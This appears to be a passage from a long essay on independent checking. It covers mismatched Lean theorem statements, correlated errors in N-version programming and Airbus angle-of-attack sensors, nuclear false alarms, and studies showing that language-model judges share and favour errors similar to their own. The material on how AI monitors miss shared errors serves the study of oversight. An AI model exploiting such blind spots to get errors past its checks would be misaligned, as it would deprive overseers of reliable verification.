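The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A Lean version written for all "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

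That mistake would soon be noticed, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If the statement mistakenly restricted n to multiples of 4, it would be true, and Fermat's own argument for n = 4 would prove it. The kernel would accept the proof, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name would think the whole theorem had been proved.

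The same distinction applies to the classification of finite simple groups. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully, and considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That view is reasonable for some errors. If the library defined one of the 26 groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if a definition were broad enough to cover groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the error.

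A paper and its code sometimes don't match. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the whole paper, but a reader could wrongly take "checked in Lean" to mean that it did.

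Even when a proof's final statement is right, the steps before it may not mean what their names suggest. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared parts of Anthropic's Lean proof with the papers it follows. The final theorem matches, but some intermediate results cover only the special cases that the proof needs. This doesn't weaken the proof of Fermat's theorem, but it would matter to someone who reused one of those results thinking it was the general version.

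Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, calls the accumulation of such unchecked meanings "semantic debt". Guu encountered the problem while connecting two large Lean projects, one on the classification of finite simple groups. A later update can change what a definition means while every proof that uses it still compiles, so someone has to review the meaning again after each change. Guu expects maintainers and expert communities to keep doing this review, and warns that people are tempted to skip it because of the effort involved.

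## Whether the check is independent of what it checks

Several checkers, written by different people, accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That is better evidence than one checker accepting it several times, because different programmers are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if the programmers had all copied one faulty routine. Any plausibility check is similarly weakened if it shares the system's errors, since it is useful only if it works on the outputs that the system gets wrong.

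In statistics, two events are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Errors become dependent when they have causes in common. Suppose one network in a car detects pedestrians and another network checks its results. They could fail together for several reasons:

- Both learned from the same images, in which nobody had labelled people in wheelchairs.
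- Both calculate distances on the assumption that the road is flat, and the car is approaching a hill.
- Both use the same camera, and there is mud on the lens.
- Both find fog difficult.

Engineers call this a *common-cause error*, which affects both the system and its check because they depend on the same thing. Hiring another company to build the checking network might remove the shared data and the shared assumption, and a second camera would help with the mud, but neither would do much about the fog.

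### What a correlation costs

If two systems are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. For a system and a check that are each wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Both wrong | Share of the system's errors that the check gets wrong too |
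|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

So even a correlation of 0.1, which is easy to overlook, nearly triples the number of errors that get past the check.

Correlated errors are hard to detect from the alarms alone. Suppose the check produces its own answer and raises an alarm when the two answers differ, and that two wrong answers are always the same. Out of 10,000 outputs, 500 are wrong, and the check is also wrong on 500. If the errors are independent, the check catches 475 of the wrong outputs and raises 475 false alarms. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it catches about 240 and raises about 240 false alarms. Half of the alarms are real in both cases, and the worse monitor interrupts people half as often, but the number of wrong outputs that pass rises from 25 to more than 260.

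### Why separate teams make errors on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, how errors can coincide even when the teams have no contact. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that would fail on it. If two teams work separately, the probability that both programs fail on a random input is the average of θ², and

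E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be (E[θ])². The variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is added to that probability. Two separately written programs therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and two programs each fail on 1% of the easy inputs and 41% of the hard ones. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs overall. If the programs share nothing but their inputs, so that their failures are independent within each group, both fail on 0.01% of the easy inputs and 16.8% of the hard ones, or 1.7% of all inputs. That is almost seven times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

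Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, so that the inputs that are hard for one program may be easy for the other. The covariance of the two difficulties replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose the check, like the system, has a 41% failure rate on a tenth of the inputs and 1% on the rest, but its hard tenth does not overlap with the system's. Both are then wrong on 0.09% of inputs, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent.

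A good argument for structural checks over a second system of the same kind is that the same conditions can impair both systems without affecting the check. Fog makes it hard for any camera network to recognize pedestrians, but a structural check can still calculate that a reported pedestrian has moved at 250 metres per second.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers had hoped to get reliable programs through *N-version programming*, which means having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. By the mid-1980s, the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 relied on two programs whose outputs a computer compared continuously. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

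Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

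Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than the average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from California, was right on 99.9% of all inputs but failed on all 323 of those. Anyone using version 20 to check version 8 would have had a wrong result to compare against every time version 8 failed.

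Voting still helped. The published failure counts imply that a majority of three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program, a reduction by a factor of about 19. If the programs failed independently, a majority would fail on about 1 input in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

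The specification did not cause either mistake, and a preliminary analysis found that every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Even the programmer with the most real-time systems experience made several of the same mistakes as others. One possible explanation, according to Knight and Leveson, is that compilers and tests catch most random slips, so the faults that survive are disproportionately misconceptions that people share. If so, when a system has passed many tests, a similar system may be especially likely to repeat its remaining errors.

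### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three former students attacked the experiment in a series of papers. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after the first publication.

The critics considered the programming casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested their own programs, and that the average failure rate of 0.07% was far lower than any published for a UCLA experiment. They had kept the acceptance tests short because longer ones might have removed the faults they wanted to study. They also pointed out that every N-version experiment they knew of had found related faults, whatever kind of testing its programmers used.

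Avizienis and Lyu reported a different result from their experiment at UCLA, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because many of the programs in their own experiment had failed on the same input through faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the code. The UCLA researchers had not published how often their programs failed together, so their results could not show whether the programs failed independently.

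They also disputed that the UCLA programs were more diverse. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with 6 for the missile problem, but much of the extra length was instructions on which algorithms and variables to use, and these would have made the programs more alike.

Joseph, another critic, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a majority failure even when the failing programs gave different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no usable answer has failed too. That is right for an aircraft that must keep flying, but Joseph's point is stronger for a monitor. A monitor that compares two different wrong answers raises an alarm, so it misses only wrong answers that match. The number of joint failures is therefore an upper limit on the errors such a monitor would miss. For a yes-or-no output such as the launch decision, though, two wrong answers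 always match.

The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a later NASA-led experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, for which programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs. According to the reply, its development method was closely related to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the analysis. Its results were also inconsistent with the programs failing independently. Voting again helped considerably, since a single program failed on about 0.6% of 921,000 inputs and a majority vote among three failed on about 0.02%.

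Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for their particular problem. They did not conclude that N-version programming never works, and their programs had at most about a thousand lines. But anyone who multiplies two error rates is assuming independence, and after these experiments that assumption needs evidence.

### Checks that programmers write into the code

A program can be checked by running a second program or by adding checks to the program itself, for example that a distance is never negative. *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall, 1990) compared these two methods on the missile problem. Each of 24 programmers first wrote checks from the specification alone, then received an existing program and added checks after reading its code.

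The programmers differed greatly in how well they did. Some checks could have caught an error but were in the wrong place in the program, and many raised false alarms. Combining checks based on the specification with checks based on the code was more effective than using specification-based checks alone.

Even so, the checks exposed faults that had gone unnoticed when 28 versions of the program voted on a million inputs. According to Leveson and colleagues, this is because a vote compares only final results, while a check inside the program can test intermediate values. If a program calculates a wrong angle and still reaches the right decision, the vote finds nothing, but a check on the angle can detect the error.

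This suggests that a monitor of an AI system should test intermediate outputs, such as each step of a calculation, where it can. It also suggests some caution about who writes the checks. A programmer who thinks three points lie on a line only when the angle is 0 would write a check that misses the same cases, and reading someone else's code does not correct that belief.

### Two frozen sensors on an Airbus

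On 27 November 2008, an XL Airways Germany Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes the flight, 888T, as a check of the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand.

One of the checks concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Three small vanes on the A320's fuselage measure the angle, and computers normally stop the pilot from exceeding a safe limit. The crew intended to slow down until this protection took over.

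Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the vanes. According to the investigation report, quoted at length in Code7700's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze at cruising altitude. Their vanes stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and stayed there for the remaining 40 minutes of the flight, while sensor 3 still worked.

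Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019), by the avionics engineer Peter Lemme, uses the flight 888T accident to explain the flaw in majority voting, which discounts whichever sensor disagrees with the rest. The two frozen sensors agreed with each other, so the working sensor became the outlier as soon as the true angle of attack began to rise.

The frozen values were also plausible, because about 4 degrees was the correct angle during cruise. When the captain slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet, the true angle increased, but the two frozen sensors still showed a safe one, and the protection never activated. A stall warning sounded at 99 knots, which the Flight Safety Foundation traces to sensor 3, the one that had been outvoted. The crew lost control during the recovery, and the recordings stopped 62 seconds after the warning began.

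The three sensors had separate housings, but they were of the same kind, and the same rinse reached at least two of them. A vote among them could handle a random breakdown, but not a cause that affected the majority. Antonante and colleagues derived this limit for three obstacle detectors.

The aircraft also had a different kind of check, which did detect the problem. In steady flight, lift has to balance weight, and lift depends on speed and angle of attack. One computer used this relation to estimate the aircraft's weight, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. If an aircraft halves its speed at the same angle of attack, the wing produces roughly a quarter of the lift, so a frozen angle reading makes a slowing aircraft seem much too light. The two estimates differed, and a cockpit display showed the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight. The investigators found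 that the crew did not notice it.

Ice did not affect the take-off weight or the fuel record, so the comparison could reveal an error even when two of the three sensors agreed on the wrong value. It could not show which input was wrong, and the message mentioned weight, not the angle of attack.

In 2014, a similar fault had the opposite effect and activated the protection when it should not have. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* describes how two sensors froze during a climb and later read 4.5 degrees, above the limit of 4.2 for the aircraft's speed. The flight computer disregarded the third sensor, which was correct, and the protection lowered the nose. The crew regained control and landed safely.

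Satcom Guru argues that the simplest and most effective remedy is to recognize a failed sensor without comparing it with others of its kind, and that adding sensors is the most complex. A computer could test for a large constant error during the take-off run, or for a reading that changes faster than the aircraft can move. Neither test would catch a vane that froze at the correct cruising angle. To catch that, a monitor would have to use an expectation such as the weight balance, or the rule that the angle must change when the aircraft slows from 300 knots to 100.

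### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made it cheap to produce extra versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, and that people have begun to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. Developers also use one model to check another's answers. How well both practices work depends on whether different models make different errors.

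*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. Its main measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. This excludes correct answers, on which accurate models often agree simply because both are right. On one set of questions, the models agreed on 60% of their joint errors, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time.

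Models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors, but accurate models made highly similar errors even when they came from different developers. Replacing a weak checking model with a stronger one may therefore help less than the stronger model's accuracy suggests.

The share of errors a monitor would miss depends on both the 60% match rate and how often both models are wrong. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong and are both wrong on 5%. If their answers match on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer to 3% of all questions, so comparing them catches 7 of every 10 errors each model makes. If their errors were independent and a third of the shared ones matched by chance, they would give the same wrong answer to only about 0.3% of questions.

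*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a broader measure, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. Suppose both answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, and a third of those joint errors would match, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. The actual measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it captures cases where both models were close to choosing the same wrong answer.

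With this measure, the study found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The researchers also had models judge other models' answers. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, assessed 38 models on about 8,700 questions each. Judges tended to favour models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. This is a problem for a monitor, because a judge with this bias tends to accept errors it would make itself.

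Part of the similarity may come from the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may prefer them, and that some questions are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that when difficulty varies, even models with nothing else in common will share errors. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error, since two accurate models would both be marked wrong for the same correct answer. These explanations matter more for finding out whether models are converging than for using one model to check another, because a joint error on a hard question gets past the monitor whatever its cause.

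The models in both studies are now well behind the best, but Churilov provides newer evidence, having found 104 package names that all five models tested had invented. Unrelated inventions would almost never match, because so many names are possible, so the models must have learned similar patterns for naming packages.

### When a similar model writes or learns the check

Suppose a language model reads invoices and also writes a short program to test whether the items add up to the total. The model may misread an invoice, but the program will still add correctly. Someone can read the program's few lines and try it on invoices with known errors. After that, it hardly matters who wrote it, because the expectation it tests comes from arithmetic rather than from the model.

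The leap-year function in the previous section is different, because the model may repeat its mistake when it writes the tests. If it does, the tests contain the mistake even though they run as ordinary code, separate from the model. A check is independent only if its expectation comes from a source other than the system, and running the check on another computer or in a fresh conversation does not provide one. The repeated errors that Tan and colleagues studied persist through a fresh attempt.

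A learned check is harder to assess because nobody can directly inspect what it treats as plausible. A verifier trained on the same text as the system, or a check read from the system's own layers, probably shares some of the system's errors. Training the verifier on errors that people have found and labelled makes it less dependent on the system, provided they did not use a similar model to label them.

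Checking a model's output against an outside source is usually safer, as when radar is used to confirm or contradict a satellite, but the source does not always stay independent. Package registries were independent of language models until attackers began registering the package names that models invent. An invented name can now pass a registry check because the model's error led an attacker to register it.

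Designers can measure dependence if errors are common enough. When the system and the check are each wrong 5% of the time, both should be wrong in two or three of 1,000 cases with known answers if their errors are independent, and in about 26 if the correlation is 0.5. Measuring how often the check catches the system's real errors is simpler, because that rate already includes the effect of any shared causes.

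Neither method works when errors are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical systems require. For commercial aircraft, that means at most about one failure in a billion hours. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours, which easily meets this standard. But an engineer would have to run them for about a million years to observe even one joint failure.

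## False warnings of nuclear attack and what exposed them

Officers at nuclear warning centres have had to judge within minutes whether a report of incoming missiles, sometimes with very high stated confidence, fitted everything else they knew. A plausibility check does this automatically. Most of the false warnings were exposed because either the reported attack had a pattern that no real attack would have, or separate sensors that should have detected the missiles found nothing.

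### The American warning chain

In 1979 and 1980, the United States watched for missiles with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars, which detect the missile itself. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) analysed the data in Colorado and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, and a backup centre in Maryland.

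In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call the use of sensors that rely on two different physical effects *dual phenomenology*. A real attack is expected to show up on both kinds of sensor. This is a good check because the two kinds have different weaknesses. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce the radar track of a missile. The moon can produce misleading radar returns, but it doesn't look like a burning motor to an infrared sensor.

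A real attack should also trigger the sensors in a particular order. Satellites should detect every launch almost at once. Coastal radars should then pick up missiles from submarines within minutes, and the northern radars should pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes later. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, puts radar detection at about halfway through the flight. The lack of a radar track in the first 15 minutes or so is therefore not evidence against an attack by these missiles.

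The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to all four command posts, while the other radars reported only to NORAD. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with some of the data behind it.

When the data were ambiguous or threatening, officers held a conference call. A missile display conference joined the duty officers at the command posts. A threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

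| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences, nearly seven a day, dealt with matters such as natural sources of heat and changes to the sensors. There were almost certainly four threat assessment conferences, although GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980. A White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), states that officers kept the alarm below that level. The lower count also agrees with *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), which reports either zero or two such conferences in each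 year from 1977 to 1983.

Sensors that fail for unrelated reasons rarely raise false alarms at the same time. Suppose half of the 78 possible threats in 1979 came from satellites and half from radars, all at random times. Barrett and colleagues assume that officers need about three and a half minutes to resolve an alarm. A satellite alarm and a radar alarm would then overlap about once in 50 years. If one sensor were enough to trigger a warning, there would be a warning every four or five days.

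The protection was weaker in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a historian of nuclear command systems, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. Strategic intelligence is a judgement about how likely an attack is, so in a crisis it might already be positive, and a false alarm from either satellites or radars would then be enough for high confidence. American forces were on heightened alert for 30 days during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. At the 1979 rate, there would be about six possible threats in 30 days.

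According to Blair, NORAD would also have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have disabled it. NORAD could therefore have taken a broken sensor as confirmation of a false warning, which the sensor would not have confirmed if it had been working.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The stated certainty was 99.9%, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar had detected the rising moon. According to Borning, nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should behave.

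Officers could not check the radar against infrared satellites, because the first of those that NORAD relied on in 1979 was not launched until 1970. According to *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular account from Today I Found Out, they doubted the warning after Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war while its leader is in the enemy's largest city.

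Khrushchev's location was an independent check on the warning because a radar error could not affect it. But the check was available only by luck. If he had been in Moscow, the moon rising over Greenland would still have triggered the warning, and his location would not have helped show that it was false.

A check against the moon's position would have been more dependable, since astronomers can predict it years ahead. It would also have been easy to write, but only for someone who had already realised that the moon might cause a false alarm.

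### Exercise data that looked like a real attack

On the morning of 9 November 1979, the displays at all four American command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that officers had practised responding to just this kind of attack.

The missiles came from a simulation that software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent to the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and many later accounts repeat this. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls that version a distortion.

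The pattern gave officers no reason to doubt the warning. People who design a realistic exercise use the same knowledge of Soviet forces that officers would use to judge whether an attack was plausible. The exercise data therefore looked like a real attack even though none was happening, just as the wrong pipe flows balanced perfectly.

The agreement among the command posts didn't help either. All four displays depended on NORAD's computer, so they were four copies of one report.

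Sensor data exposed the error described in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, passed on an explanation by the defence secretary, Harold Brown. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions within 60 seconds because they received some sensor data directly.

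Brown also reported that the satellites and radars were working normally. This matters because a sensor that has stopped working detects no missiles either.

Checking the sensor data exposed the false warning because the simulated missiles had entered the system at NORAD's computer, after the point where the direct lines to the other command posts branched off. Four months later, on 6 March 1980, test data entered at an earlier point when an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data as real (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *NORAD False Events*, 1980). NORAD's display might have matched that station's data, so comparing them might not have exposed the error.

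Officers recognised the mistake immediately, this time because a general was supervising the test and the team had told all the participants about it 72 hours in advance. Direct sensor data can only expose errors that arise further along the chain. To catch an error at the satellite station, an officer would need the radars or, as here, to know what the station was doing.

### How long NORAD believed the 1979 warning

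Accounts of this differ considerably:

- Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* has NORAD recognising and correcting the error in three minutes.
- Brown told Carter that officers had conclusively judged the threat false in less than six minutes.
- Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives three minutes as the length of the false transmission, and eight as the time until NORAD declared its confidence that no attack was under way.
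- A later headline from the National Security Archive has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an "attack was underway".

The first three are compatible. The magazine may have mistaken the length of the transmission for the time taken to recognise the error. The six- and eight-minute figures may refer to different events, such as the conference's judgement and NORAD's formal statement.

Only the headline gives the opposite conclusion after the same eight minutes. It is also hard to reconcile with White House procedures, under which a medium or high assessment by NORAD would have immediately turned the call into a missile attack conference. No such conference took place. The headline may be missing the word "no".

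NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very likely false. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and Brown conceded in his memo that NORAD's staff could not immediately identify the data as false. Doubts probably arose after about a minute, and a formal conclusion took six to eight minutes.

### A failed chip

The warning of 3 June 1980 was much less convincing. At 2:26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The display cleared, and then intercontinental missiles appeared. After another interval, submarine missiles appeared on the Pentagon's display. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

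- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The display did not follow any logical pattern or sequence that a missile launch would produce.
- The command posts were receiving significantly different indications.

Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes the missile count going from two to zero and then to 200. Missiles in flight don't vanish and return in greater numbers. The officers relied on much the same expectation that Kang and colleagues built into their flicker check for cars in a video.

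The fault was in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. To test its lines, NORAD continuously sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200. The errors appeared in different places for different command posts, so their displays disagreed. Borning adds that the messages lacked the standard error-detection codes, which would probably have revealed the altered digits without anyone having to consider what the numbers meant.

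The randomness made the fault easy to recognise. If the chip had sent the same steady, believable count to every command post, only the sensor data would have contradicted it, as in 1979.

This time too, the sensors connected directly to the command posts gave no indication of hostile missiles, according to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980). *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology by Budura (1980), likewise lists no detections by any sensor. It also records that the Atlantic Command incorrectly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles during the alarm, so a report from another headquarters was not necessarily good confirmation.

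The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference after the command posts had decided the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, the purpose was to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The number of these conferences is therefore not a measure of how often officers took a warning seriously.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June, false missiles appeared again, and again only on the displays that NORAD's computers supplied. Budura's chronology also includes a smaller incident on 28 May and notes that in all three incidents, large counts such as 200 or 2,000 appeared suddenly and different centres saw different numbers.

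### Which warning woke Brzezinski

Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Odom called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was one minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches.

The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this incident to 9 November 1979. That date fits Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, but it doesn't fit the time of day. Forden puts the 1979 alarm shortly before 9 a.m., whereas the alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The Archive has since quoted a remark by Odom, dated 3 June 1980, about having monitored the conference call "last night".

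The figure of 2,200 is another clue, because it contains only twos and zeros, like the numbers the failed chip produced. The figure of 250 doesn't fit this pattern. If Gates had the hour right, the call almost certainly came on 3 June 1980, and later accounts mistakenly gave it the cause of the more famous alarm.

In that case, Brzezinski nearly woke the president over a warning that officers at the command posts found illogical. The officers could see the count jump and compare it with other displays, but Brzezinski, by Gates's account, heard only a total and then a larger one. A real attack would also produce a growing number of missiles, so the summary he received was more plausible than the data it came from.

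### Five missiles from Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow. His job was to validate warnings from a new Soviet satellite system. The system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Petrov told TIME that the satellites had reported the launches "with the highest degree of certainty".

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out what probably happened. The Soviet satellites looked at the American missile fields from the side, across the edge of the Earth. A rising missile would stand out against black space, and the long path through the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from clouds and snow.

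Cosmos 1382's viewing angle was supposed to prevent false alarms, but it caused one that night. The satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in line, so high clouds over Montana could reflect far more sunlight than usual into the satellite's infrared sensors. Little atmosphere would have lain above such clouds to absorb the light.

Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but they point out that the Soviet Union apparently began watching the same fields from a second angle the following year. No reflection could have caused false reports from both satellites at once. Petrov's five reports in 1983 all came from one satellite and probably had the same cause, so the later ones added little to the first.

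Petrov dismissed the warning, mainly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. His briefings had described an American attack as a massive strike intended to overwhelm Soviet forces, which five missiles could not do. This reasoning is sound as a test for a full first strike, but it has several gaps.

A check based on expected size would also reject a real attack that was small. A country might launch a few missiles by mistake, a rogue commander might launch them, or an attacker might target only a handful of command centres. Petrov's test would have classified all of these as false alarms.

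The satellites reported the launches one after another, and a massive attack might also begin with a handful of detections. Seeing only five missiles in the first few seconds would therefore be weak evidence of a false alarm. The evidence becomes stronger with every minute in which no others appear, but waiting uses up the time that early warning is meant to provide.

Petrov's expectation that a real attack would involve many missiles helped him recognize a small false alarm, but the most worrying gap is that it would have made a large one more convincing. The number of false missiles depended on how many clouds reflected the sun. Forden suggests that if the system had reported hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake.

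Petrov also doubted the alarm because ground radars showed nothing unusual and he distrusted the new satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The radar evidence was weak at first, because missiles from Montana would not have come into view for several more minutes. According to BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, a separate group of satellite radar operators had also registered no missiles, but Petrov's instructions treated them only as a support service. Petrov also said the alarm's strength and clarity had made him suspicious.

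He was still uncertain, and told TIME that he had put the chances that the warning was real at 50-50. Even at those odds, rejecting it was defensible. The Soviet Union would still have had most of its forces after a strike by five missiles, while confirming a false warning could have contributed to starting a nuclear war.

### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces who co-wrote the article on the satellite error, disputes a common assumption in popular accounts that Soviet leaders would have launched their missiles if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

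Podvig mainly argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on a warning alone. It had organised its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. During the 1980s, it began preparing to launch while an attack was in progress, but even then it would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. An early warning could have triggered at most a preliminary command that readied the forces to retaliate.

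Podvig also points out that Petrov was near the bottom of a long chain. The computer sent such alarms up automatically, and at least three command centres above Petrov's would have assessed this one: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig considers it certain that someone would have recognised the error.

This account is more persuasive than the popular version because it describes how the Soviet system worked instead of assuming it resembled the American one. Officers higher up would also have had more time, and after about 15 minutes the radars could have given real evidence that no missiles were coming. But frightened leaders might not have followed the military plans. Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, and he considers Petrov's decision courageous and correct.

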